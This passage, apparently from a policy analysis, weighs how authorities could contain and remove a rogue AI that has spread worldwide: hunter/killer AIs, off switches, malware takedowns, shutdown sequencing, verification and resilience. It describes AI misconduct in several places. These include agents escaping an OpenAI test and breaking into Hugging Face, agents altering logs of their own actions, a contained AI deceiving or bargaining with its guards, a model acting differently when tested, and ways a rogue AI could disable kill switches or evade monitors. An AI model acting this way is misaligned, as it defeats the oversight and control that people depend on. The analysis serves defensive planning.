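Even with the owners' consent, a hunter AI could do great damage by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The software had permission to run on those computers, and no opponent was resisting it.

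### Control or the ability to win

A hunter that must wait for approval, stay out of certain networks and never alter itself would be slower and more predictable than a rogue AI that can act without asking anyone. Vermeer therefore suspects that no hunter can both beat the rogue AI and remain under human control. Gruetzemacher agrees that an effective hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. If they are right, responders must choose between a controlled hunter that may lose and an unconstrained one that may itself go rogue.

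Neither author has test results to support this, and the two AIs would have different jobs. The rogue AI has to obtain chips, avoid detection and pursue its goals, while the hunter only has to recognise it and delete it. Virus scanners can't decide for themselves what to do, yet they routinely delete malware written by clever programmers if someone has told them what to look for. An exact copy of a known weights file would be just as easy to recognise. People would have to give the hunter more freedom only if the rogue AI altered, encrypted or split up its weights.

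Some restraints also hinder removal less than others. If a person had to approve each deletion and each approval took one minute, 100 people could approve the deletion of 13,000 copies in a little over two hours. That might be fast enough against copies that had lost their network connections, but not against copies that could each make another within an hour.

Whether to accept a less restrained hunter depends partly on how sure responders are that the threat is real. In this invented example, a restrained hunter has a 30% chance of removing a rogue AI and a 2% chance of escaping control, while an unrestrained one has a 60% chance of removing it and a 30% chance of escaping. The table gives the chance that at least one rogue AI is running afterwards, counting an escaped hunter as rogue. It assumes that removal and escape are independent and that people have no other way to stop either AI.

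| Probability that the threat is real | No hunter | Restrained hunter | Unrestrained hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 44% |
| 69% | 69% | 49% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 71% | 58% |

The unrestrained hunter is the better choice only above 69%, because in a false alarm it can create a rogue AI where there was none. Even above that threshold, the table overstates its value by counting all failures as equally bad. An unrestrained hunter that fails may leave people with two rogue AIs, rather than the one they would still have if a restrained hunter failed.

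Vermeer considers pairing the hunter with a guardrail AI, a second system that watches it. He cites a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was good enough to win about ten games in eleven against its overseer, oversight succeeded 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game. Vermeer adds that guardrails strong enough to keep control might leave the hunter unable to compete.

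The rogue AI might also persuade the hunter to change sides. Gruetzemacher expects an AI facing removal to resist with persuasion and deception as well as technical means. He is writing about human opponents, but a hunter that can read and reason could be persuaded too, especially if it came from the same model as its target. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents recruited other agents that had been doing something else.

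### Does more computing power mean more ability?

Defenders would have a large advantage in computing power. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather chips from scattered machines while fighting security measures, whereas people could give a hunter whole data centres. A centre with 100,000 H100 chips could run 6,250 copies of a 1-terabyte model. A rogue AI with $1 million a month to rent chips could run 20 to 35. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restraints on the hunter, but only if an AI's capability depends on its computing power.

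Extra computing power helps with tasks where a system can make many attempts and check the results. If each attempt to find a flaw has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance and 500 have more than 99%. But more computing power does not help if the chance per attempt is zero, as it would be if the hunter AI could not recognise an encrypted piece of the rogue AI's weights. It also cannot make a foreign government decide faster whether to let the hunter in.

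The hunter also has the harder task, because it must remove every copy while the rogue AI needs only one to survive. A hunter that removed 99% of 13,000 copies would leave 130. If every copy then made one new copy an hour, there would be 13,000 again within seven hours. To have an even chance of removing all 13,000 in a single sweep, the hunter would need about a 99.995% chance of removing each one. Computing power would be more useful in a continuous hunt, where the hunter could search the same networks again every few minutes.

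The data centres would also make a hunter more dangerous if it escaped control, since it would start with the resources that the first rogue AI had to steal. This risk would be much larger if the hunter installed full copies of itself on every network it searched than if it did all its reasoning in data centres that people could switch off.

### The problem with an off switch

People would want an off switch for either tool, to use once the crisis was over or sooner if the tool began deleting the wrong things. But the rogue AI could use the switch too, as Vermeer warns, and police have already used one against hackers. French police and the FBI gained access to the system that Chinese state-backed hackers used to control PlugX, a program for stealing information, and ordered the program to delete itself, according to Courthouse News. The command was part of PlugX's own code, and it worked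 just as it would have if the hackers had sent it.

Engineers could build the switch in several ways, each with its own weakness. The hunter could accept shutdown orders only if they carry a valid digital signature, but the rogue AI might steal the signing key. The hunter could instead stop unless it regularly received permission to continue, like a chip with an operating licence, but then the rogue AI could stop it by blocking the messages. A fixed expiry date needs no messages. The Welchia worm, released in 2003, was set to delete itself at the start of 2004. But the crisis may outlast the date, and people can't stop the program earlier if it does harm.

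Vulnerability to blocked messages is probably the safer weakness for an AI sent to remove a rogue one. If the rogue AI blocks the messages, people lose the use of the AI they sent, but they don't have to fight it as well.

### What happened when people tried something similar

#### Welchia

In August 2003, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Blaster was infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed in an update. An unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, then tried to download and install Microsoft's update and restart the computer, according to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003).

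Welchia flooded company networks with traffic as it searched for new computers to infect. The security firm Symantec reported "severe disruptions" at large companies and raised Welchia's threat rating from level 2 to level 4. Welchia's author had apparently meant it to clean up after Blaster, but Vincent Weafer of Symantec told Internet News that it was preventing administrators from doing so.

The US Navy had avoided Blaster by updating its antivirus software, but Welchia got through and brought web services on 50,000 of the Navy's computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had spent weeks testing Microsoft's update, because earlier updates had caused problems, and was about to install it. Welchia's author did not leave that decision to the Navy. The computer scientist Weaver (2003) said in *Re: msblast.d and a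 review of defensive worms* that the episode should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of worms that defend computers.

A modern hunter could search far more carefully than Welchia did, so it might avoid flooding networks with traffic. The lack of consent is a more lasting problem, because outsiders rarely know which machines can't safely be restarted. Even a simple worm like Welchia could install an update that fixed the flaw it had used to get in. A rogue AI that did the same would shut out any hunter that relied on that flaw.

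#### Emotet

Later operations relied on police and courts rather than a self-spreading program. Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malicious software, such as ransomware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2021) reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been part of the network between April 2020 and January 2021.

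The police gained access to the servers that controlled Emotet and replaced the malware there with a file of their own, so they didn't have to break into the infected computers. Those computers downloaded the file as a routine Emotet update, which cut them off from the criminals. On 25 April 2021, the file made Emotet uninstall itself from roughly one million remaining computers, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). The police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. Bertram said in a talk on the Frankfurt prosecutors' work that the Emotet file itself stayed on each computer in quarantine.

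The legal basis varied by country. According to JD Supra's *U.S. Takes Part in Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Netwalker Ransomware*, the FBI applied for a warrant to search certain servers, while foreign police replaced the files on servers in their own countries. Europol confirmed in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office led the April removal. WaterISAC noted some uncertainty about whether the removal included computers in the United States. A bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, is meant to give the same office clear powers to repel cyberattacks, which suggests that its existing powers are open to dispute.

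#### PlugX

The operation against PlugX had a firmer legal basis in the United States but a smaller reach. After the French security company Sekoia found a way to send the deletion command, the FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not disrupt anything else on the infected computers. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025).

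Elsewhere, each government had to decide for itself whether to take part, because Sekoia's researchers worried about the legal problems of cleaning other people's computers on a large scale, The Record reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in removal and ten took part. The campaign sent 59,475 removal commands, reaching at most 2–3% of the about 2.5 million infections that Security Affairs reported in more than 170 countries. That total probably counts some computers more than once, because their internet addresses change.

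PlugX also spreads on USB drives, and an infected drive that is unplugged during the cleanup keeps its copy. According to SecurityWeek, Sekoia had a more thorough method that could clean connected drives, but the campaign mostly used the simpler command because it was less intrusive. A government trying to remove a rogue AI would face the same choice between leaving some copies behind and interfering more with people's machines.

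#### Why a rogue AI would be harder

| | Welchia | Emotet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Self-spreading program | Police file in a routine update | Built-in deletion command |
| Scale | 50,000 Navy computers slowed | About 1 million computers cleaned | About 4,258 American computers and networks cleaned |
| Legal basis | None | Warrants and national police powers | Nine warrants in the United States, national decisions elsewhere |

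Emotet and PlugX both depended on central servers, and anyone who controlled those servers could send commands to the infected computers. A rogue AI would not need a central server. Its copies could work separately or exchange messages through ordinary websites, and they would have no reason to obey an order to delete themselves.

The malware also stayed much the same while officials prepared to remove it. Three months passed between the Emotet takeover and the removal, and 16 months between Sekoia's discovery of the PlugX server and the expiry of the last American warrant. In three months, a rogue AI that copied itself once or twice an hour could complete more than 2,000 rounds of copying. It could also study the first few removals and change whatever had given it away.

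In November 2021, ten months after the takeover, Emotet's human operators began to rebuild their network with the help of TrickBot, another criminal network whose infected computers could install Emotet again. The removal had worked on the computers, but the people who understood Emotet were still free to start over. If the opponent were an AI, any surviving copy of it would have the knowledge needed to rebuild.

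### What AI can already do in cyber defence

The clearest progress is in finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploits them. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that do this without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Such repairs would leave a rogue AI with fewer machines to break into, and they don't require sending another AI after it or getting permission to enter anyone else's network. However, they would not remove copies that were already running.

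AI also helped defenders during an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by analysing what the intruders had done. That is a much more limited task than pursuing an intruder across other organisations' networks. Defenders also cannot count on AI to notice a capable opponent, since Anthropic's monitor missed half of the simulated attacks in the company's own test.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI will increase the effect of cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. The same shortage would limit a hunt for a rogue AI across thousands of networks, so AI could help responders a great deal even if people made all the important decisions. However, the shortage would not have limited the rogue AI, which would have needed no human experts.

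Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, call for research into ways of weakening or disabling a hostile AI. They are concerned with military agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, and that might copy themselves beyond their makers' control. Their proposals include:

- systems that learn what normal activity looks like in a power or water network and report anything unusual
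- tools for internet backbones and cloud companies that detect abnormal copying early
- decoy machines that lure the AI into a closed environment, where people can study or dismantle it
- corrupted data that makes the AI less effective or erratic

Decoys look particularly promising because they stay on the defenders' own machines. If one in ten of the vulnerable servers with suitable chips were a decoy, and a rogue AI could not tell the difference, it would have a 90% chance of entering at least one decoy by the time it had broken into 22 servers. If only one in a hundred were a decoy, reaching the same chance would take about 230 break-ins. Corrupted data is riskier, since an erratic AI inside an electricity company's control system could be worse than a purposeful one.

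A hunter/killer AI that broke into networks on its own initiative would fit Dubber and Lazar's description of a military cyber agent. They warn that governments will rush such agents into use before testing them properly, and this warning applies even more in an emergency. They also point out that stolen cyber weapons spread quickly among criminals, so a government that built a hunter/killer AI would have to guard its weights as carefully as those of the AI it was meant to stop.

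### Relatively more likely, but speculative

Vermeer concludes that tool AI appears "relatively more likely to be effective" than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls it highly speculative. He considers both of those alternatives very poor, and he gives no probabilities. His reasons are that these tools could target the rogue AI itself, would do less damage to the infrastructure people need, and could draw on far more computing power than the rogue AI had. Tool AI is also the only one of his options that could find and delete individual copies while leaving the machines in use. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they can't immediately cut off the data centres, networks and power that a rogue AI depends on.

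His judgement is more convincing for the hunter than for digital vermin, which would take computing power from hospitals as well as from the AI and might outlive the crisis. It is also more convincing for machines whose owners cooperate, where a hunter could be little more than a very good virus scanner and people could keep it under tight control. On machines where owners refuse or the rogue AI has taken over, the hunter would need the freedom that makes it dangerous, and no experiment has yet shown that it would beat the rogue AI.

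## In what order would measures be used, and how would anyone know that the AI was gone?

No single measure could reliably both stop a widely copied AI from spreading and remove it. A hunter/killer AI might delete some copies while the rest multiplied, and an internet shutdown might stop copies from multiplying without deleting any. Responders would have to combine measures, and the order matters because some measures disable others.

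Vermeer describes a layered strategy that starts by using tool AI to try to remove the rogue AI directly. An internet shutdown follows, to limit the spread and coordination of whatever is left. The electromagnetic pulse is a last resort, mainly for a rogue AI that also has a strong presence in the physical world. Gruetzemacher would instead contain the AI first, by disabling the infrastructure it depends on, and then use tool AI to remove it.

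Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree less about the order than they seem to. Vermeer offers his sequence as an example, not a fixed plan, and Gruetzemacher includes AI countermeasures among his mildest steps, for incidents that don't justify disrupting infrastructure. The order becomes a problem only once an AI has spread so widely that responders are considering both a hunt and a shutdown.

### Hunt first or contain first

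If the hunt comes first and succeeds, nobody needs to shut down the internet. The hunter can also travel over working networks. But the rogue AI can use the same networks to make new copies during the hunt, and copies that survive a first encounter with the hunter can warn the others. RAND adds that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so time spent on an unsuccessful hunt could also make the later shutdown less effective.

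Whether hunting first works depends largely on how quickly the hunter can search everywhere compared with how quickly the AI copies itself. In the earlier example, a hunter removes 99% of 13,000 copies, and each of the 130 left makes one new copy an hour. If a search takes one hour, the 130 become 260 by the end of the next search, and removing 99% of those leaves about three, so hunting first works. If a search takes eight hours, the 130 become more than 33,000, and removing 99% leaves about 330, so the hunter is losing. The hunter breaks even if a search takes about 6.6 hours.

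Containment removes this time limit. If the copies can't multiply, three searches reduce 13,000 to an average of 0.013, which means about a 1% chance that any copy survives, however long the searches take. That figure is too low because it is based on every copy having the same chance of escaping each search, and copies that survive one search are probably the best hidden. Containment is also expensive. If technicians had to carry the hunter from site to site and each search took a week, three searches would take 21 days. An internet shutdown that stopped a tenth of the world economy for that long, at an illustrative cost of $30 billion a day, would cost $630 billion.

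Nobody has built a hunter, so nobody knows how long a search would take. Relying on an untested one would be risky if the AI is spreading quickly, for example by copying itself every hour, so containing it first seems the better default in that case. Hunting first makes more sense if the AI spreads slowly or if the owners of most of the machines it could use have already installed the hunter.

### How the measures interfere

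Whichever order responders choose, each measure takes something away from the others.

| Measure | Effect on the other measures | How to reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdown | Separates hunters from the people who control them and from machines they have not yet searched | Keep private links for responders and hunt inside each isolated site |
| Power cut | Stops monitoring, and prevents hunters from searching or deleting anything on the machines | Save the logs first and restart the machines offline |
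| Electromagnetic pulse | Damages the grid, computers and communications that every other measure needs | Use it last, if at all |
| Hunter/killer AI | Produces break-ins and traffic that monitors may mistake for the rogue AI | Give monitoring teams a list of every hunter and where it is running |

An internet shutdown would stop any hunter that must regularly receive permission to continue, because it would block the permission messages. These hunters would stop at about the same time as the rogue AI lost its connections. A hunter that could continue without permission would keep working, but people could no longer correct it if it began deleting the wrong files. Vermeer's sequence has this problem at its second step, unless responders have prepared other communication links.

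Responders could avoid much of the conflict by cutting the connections between sites and leaving the network inside each site running. A cloud company could then run the hunter from its own control room in an isolated data centre. Copies of the rogue AI could still move to neighbouring machines but not leave the site. This would help homes and small offices less, because they have no staff to install a hunter by hand.

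Power cuts need similar care. A hunter can't delete a copy on a switched-off machine, and the copy may start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher mentions that authorities could disable the networks before restoring power. The machines would then restart in isolation, and technicians could search them one site at a time. People would also get their lights, refrigerators and water pumps back before anyone had to decide whether the internet was safe.

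The pulse has to come last because it would damage the machines that hunters run on. Shutting down the internet first would also make the pulse more dangerous, since governments would have fewer ways to share their evidence with other nuclear powers before launching missiles.

### Why a contained AI is still dangerous

If copies of a contained AI's weights survive, it can start again when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher compares lifting the restrictions too early to resetting the clock. The second attempt could be worse, because an AI that kept its records would know how people had responded to the first.

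A much smaller incident shows how easily this can happen. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took an internal system offline after its agents had gained control of it during cyber tests. The company blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet through a different flaw, and they went on to break into Hugging Face. They were trying to solve their test problems, not to survive a shutdown. OpenAI had not yet understood how extensively the agents were communicating, and the models it ran on the repaired machines still had the same abilities and tendencies.

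Responders may be under pressure to turn systems back on before they know what went wrong. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so it wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. A company can leave one faulty system off that long, but shutting down a country's networks for weeks would cause great harm.

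A contained AI that is still running may also try to deceive or persuade the people guarding it. It might offer to repair a hospital's records in exchange for a connection, or give investigators a false list of its copies. Requiring several people to approve each reconnection would help. If the AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and they judged independently, it would have less than a 1% chance of persuading all three. If they all relied on the same forged report, the extra approvals would add little protection.

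### What would count as removal

Responders cannot always achieve the obvious goal of deleting every copy of the weights. If the rogue AI uses an open-weight model, thousands of people may have lawful copies of the same file. Investigators would also want to keep a copy. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise thought it would be valuable to capture and study versions of a rogue model, which could help responders recognise other copies.

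A more realistic goal is to prevent any copy from running again outside human control. Responders would need to find the harness, instructions and stored memories that made the system behave as it did, find any program set to restart it, and close the routes by which it spread. But if the model itself tended to escape, removing one set of instructions would not be enough, because any new user could unintentionally start another incident.

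#### Restarting in a restricted mode

Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a "safe mode" while investigators check them, and that AI data centres may need a safe mode designed for a loss of control. In this mode, a machine would start from a trusted copy of its basic software, with its network connection off and only a few approved programs running. Technicians could inspect its disks and then restore its other functions in stages.

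The trusted copy must be made before the incident and stored where the AI can't change it. An inspection could miss weights that the AI had encrypted, because encryption hides what the data contains. A capable intruder might also have altered the software built into the machine's components, which runs before the trusted copy does.

#### Rebuilding and replacing

Defenders don't need to recognise the AI if they erase a machine and rebuild it from clean software. Hugging Face did this on a small scale after the July break-in. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company closed the flaws, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected infrastructure and changed the stolen credentials. It did this before it had determined which model was behind the attack.

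Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. This is reassuring because the company had good access to its own systems. But finding no tampering is weaker evidence when the intruder is skilled at hiding it, and few owners of infected computers could search as thoroughly.

Replacing the hardware would give the most confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher finds it unlikely that anyone would do so unless the damage came close to threatening human survival. Manufacturers sell about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, so replacing one for each of the roughly 6 billion internet users would take about five years, even if the factories were working normally. Replacing the equipment in selected AI data centres would be far more practical, but it would leave smaller models on consumer devices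 untouched.

#### Keeping some restrictions

Responders could also accept that a copy of the AI may survive, and limit what it can do. Gruetzemacher considers a case in which power returns but networks and consumer devices stay disconnected. A milder version would reconnect homes and hospitals while cloud companies kept strict limits on traffic from servers with AI chips. That milder version would do little against a rogue AI that could run on a gaming computer.

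### What nobody can prove

No inspection can cover every disk, including those in drawers and in countries that refuse access. Searches can still make a surviving copy less likely, and a calculation shows by how much. Suppose that responders think there is a 50% chance that a copy has survived, and that each search has an 80% chance of finding a copy within its reach. In the right-hand column, a surviving copy has a 20% chance of being somewhere that no search can reach.

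| Searches that found nothing | Chance of a surviving copy, if searches can reach everywhere | Chance of a surviving copy, if some places are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 1% | 17% |

More searches of the same kind would never bring the right-hand figure below about 17%, so responders would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of where the AI had sent its files. A lack of visible activity is weak evidence that the AI is gone, because a dormant file stays intact while unused, and a program that checks whether the restrictions have ended could run unnoticed for years.

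Responders would therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose that a surviving copy would cause $1,000 billion of damage, and that each search keeps the networks down for four more days at a cost of $120 billion. If the first search finds nothing, a second that can reach everywhere has a 13% chance of finding and removing a copy. It would prevent an average of $133 billion of damage, slightly more than it costs. If some places are out of reach, the chance falls to 9% and the search costs more than it saves. A threat to human survival would justify many more searches, but it would also make a 17% chance that a copy remains much harder to accept.

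Reconnecting in stages would limit the damage from a mistake. Authorities could restore one region, watch it closely, and keep the ability to isolate it again. An AI that knew of the plan could stay dormant until the last region was reconnected, so a lack of activity in the first stage would not prove that the AI was gone.

### Restarting power, communications and supplies

Gruetzemacher thinks recovery can begin once the AI is contained, even if it has not been completely removed. He would focus recovery on governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. These depend on each other, and nearly all of them need electricity.

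Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls. Operators begin with a few stations, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside power. They use these to start larger ones, and reconnect customers in small groups to keep supply and demand in balance. They can choose which customers come back first, so they could leave data centres until last.

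Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025. Operators restored most of the supply by the next morning, and Spain used electricity from France and Morocco to restart its grid. A country whose neighbours had also shut down their grids would not have that help. Grid crews also need to talk to each other during a restart, but many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours, and phone companies rely on the same crews to restore their power.

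The harm changes in kind as an outage continues.

| Length of power outage | Typical effects |
|---|---|
| Hours | Trains, traffic lights and card payments fail, and people who rely on medical equipment at home are in danger once its batteries run out |
| Days | Phone networks fail, refrigerated food and some medicines spoil, water pressure drops, and hospitals need more generator fuel |
| Weeks | Shops and pharmacies run out of essential goods, and untreated sewage spreads disease |
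| Months | Farms, factories and repair crews lack the parts and supplies they need to restart |

Puerto Rico shows how deadly a long disruption can be. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and some homes had no power for about 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died than usual between the storm and the end of February 2018. The hurricane also blocked roads and damaged buildings, so the lack of power did not cause all of those deaths. But Puerto Rico could receive fuel, food and repair crews from unaffected places, and a worldwide shutdown would leave none.

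Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by whether it leaves people able to change course, as well as by its speed. He thinks a recovery that restored the infrastructure but concentrated power in a few hands would be inadequate. For example, an emergency government that kept control of all communications after the crisis would make it harder for people to question how it had handled the AI.

### Why resilience makes drastic measures usable

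A society that could get through weeks without networks would have more ways to stop a rogue AI, because its leaders could order a shutdown without expecting mass deaths. This is Gruetzemacher's main argument for resilience, the ability of people and infrastructure to withstand a disruption and recover from it. The earlier rule for weighing a measure's benefit against its harm supports this argument. In the invented example, disconnecting several countries' networks was worthwhile only if the threat was at least 33% likely to be real. If preparation halved the harm from disconnection, the threshold would fall to 17%, and leaders could act sooner, on weaker evidence.

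Governments that are prepared for a shutdown might also act more often on false alarms. Each mistaken shutdown would do less damage, but they might come to treat shutdowns as an ordinary tool. They would therefore still need a high standard of evidence before ordering one.

Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI from trying to take control, since a shutdown that people can survive is a more credible threat. This is the most speculative part of his case. Deterrence would work only on an AI that weighs its chances before acting. He also points out elsewhere that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

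#### Food, medicine and heating

He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes, including one in which cyberattacks destroy infrastructure worldwide. He says no state has acted on this work. Some countries do prepare for lesser emergencies. Finland, for example, keeps stocks of grain, fuel and medicines that would last for months. Countries would also need a way to distribute supplies when ordering systems and card payments have failed. This could be as simple as local warehouses, paper records and fuel reserved for lorries.

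Medicines are harder to store because many expire and some need refrigeration. A person with type 1 diabetes who has no insulin at home can die within days if the supply is interrupted. Gruetzemacher also mentions natural gas, whose loss would be especially dangerous in cold regions in winter.

#### Communications and manual operation

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought existing systems could be fatally compromised and the country would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They also wanted estimates of the damage their emergency measures would do, and a way to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything.

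Shortwave radio could provide some of the communications, since it can cross oceans without cables or satellites. It carries little data, but enough for orders, warnings and short technical instructions. It would be least reliable after an electromagnetic pulse, because the high-altitude nuclear explosions that produce one can also disrupt shortwave signals for hours.

Manual controls can keep essential services running when their computers can't be trusted. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within about six hours, partly by sending staff to operate switches by hand. This worked because the substations still had manual switches and the companies had people who knew how to use them. A utility that has automated its equipment and let those skills disappear could not do the same, so utilities need both manual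 switches and staff who regularly practice using them.

### Could society be hardened against a highly capable AI?

Preparing for a blackout is much easier than protecting everything an AI might attack. A society has too many power stations, laboratories, weapons, vehicles and water systems to secure them all quickly, and a capable AI would need only a few weak points. Disconnecting these systems from the internet would not guarantee their safety. Stuxnet, a program written by humans, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. An AI could also persuade or pay people to let it in. Better security might take years to install, while AI capabilities advance within months.

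Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even an AI far more intelligent than humans must obey the limits of physics, mathematics and computation, so defenders can build safeguards on those limits instead of trying to outthink it. In their example, two people protect a message against an increasingly capable AI. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt stronger encryption. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, the AI can't tell which possible message of that length is the real one, however much computing power it has.

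The AI could still try to get the key from one of the people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion may fail and may expose the AI, and that defenders can require several people to act together. They aim to make an attack slower, harder and more likely to attract attention, and don't claim that any defence is perfect. If an attack needs five steps and each has an independent 20% chance of detection, defenders have a 67% chance of noticing it before it is finished.

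Gruetzemacher applies the same idea to infrastructure. He proposes that robots stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware. Power stations would have physical shutdown controls that no one could bypass over a computer network, and restarting a station would require two people to be present. If these controls worked, it would be harder for an AI to become impossible to remove.

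Vermeer and Heitzenrater's reply is convincing for narrow systems, such as a restart authorisation or a radio link between governments, where a few people can control the equipment. It is much less convincing for a whole economy, and they themselves call it a hypothesis that still needs testing. Food stocks and hand-operated valves depend less on whether the reply is right, because they remain useful even when an AI has broken into every computer nearby. An AI with robots or human helpers could still attack them, but it would have to do so openly and in many places.

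## How can these measures be tested before they are needed?

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI that had spread around the world, so there is no record of what works. Planners have to piece together evidence from other sources:

- exercises, in which officials discuss how they would handle an invented crisis
- laboratory tests of single components, such as a chip or a monitoring program
- computer models of large systems, such as a power grid
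- drills, in which staff carry out a measure on real equipment
- reviews of smaller incidents that really happened

Which of these is useful depends on the measure.

| Measure | Most useful evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off servers or a data centre | Drills, reviews of incidents | Whether an AI that expected the shutdown would already have copied itself elsewhere |
| Chip licences | Laboratory attacks by independent teams | Whether a more capable AI would find a flaw that the teams missed |
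| Internet shutdown | Computer models, past outages, small drills | How people would cope and restart if every country lost its connections at once |
| Electromagnetic pulse or strikes | Component tests, computer models | The effect on whole cities, and how other nuclear powers would react |
| Hunter/killer AI | Contests on isolated networks, searches for planted files | Whether it would win, and stay under control, on other people's machines |
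| Government decisions | Exercises | Whether the measure that officials chose would work |

### Drills and laboratory tests

Some companies already test their systems by breaking them on purpose. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off servers at random so that engineers discover weaknesses during working hours. A cloud company could test its response to a rogue AI in a similar way. It could install a harmless program on a few machines without warning the response team, then measure how long the team took to find the program and switch off those machines.

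A few successful drills are weak evidence that a measure is reliable. A team that fails one drill in ten still has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row, so 30 straight successes show, with about 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 10%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the company would need about 300 straight successes. It could run that many drills on a few servers, but not on a whole cloud region full of customers.

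Planted files can also show how thorough a search is, which responders need to know before they reconnect a network. Testers could hide 100 harmless files that resemble pieces of a model's weights and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80, its true success rate with files hidden in that way is probably between 71% and 87%. A rogue AI may hide its copies better than the testers hid their files, so the test is more likely to overestimate the search's success rate against a real AI than to underestimate it.

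Engineers can practise restarting a power grid on a small, isolated one. In November 2018, DARPA had engineers on Plum Island, New York, try to restart a blacked-out grid while another team attacked its computers. This was more realistic than an ordinary restart drill because the opponents could adapt. But the engineers had supplies, transport and working communications a short boat ride away, which they might not have in a worldwide emergency.

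A similar contest could test a hunter/killer AI. Researchers would put the hunter on an isolated network with a copy of a capable model playing the rogue and see which won. The result would depend on how hard the model playing the rogue tried, and that model might behave differently if it detected the test.

The model might also falsify the results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In about 7% of them, the agents had altered the record of their own actions. The changes METR found were small, but anyone testing a countermeasure against a capable AI needs records that the AI can't reach.

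### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Drills and laboratory tests can't show what leaders would decide in a crisis. In October 2025, RAND published the results of Robot Insurgency, its *Infinite Potential* exercise about rogue AI. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. They played the US president's senior security advisers, meeting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

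In the first part of the story, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

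RAND had 50 players: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth had 11 officials.

#### Why attribution mattered so much

The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack.

| Suspected attacker | What the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and acting first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
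| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Working quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

A government can't easily mobilise its forces against China while asking for its close cooperation. If it wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it would lose time and alienate a country whose help it needed. This is why the players considered rapid attribution, the ability to identify the attacker quickly, so important. They also wanted to know whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate or accidental.

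While the players were unsure who was responsible, they looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense in any case. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

#### What the players wanted to do about the AI

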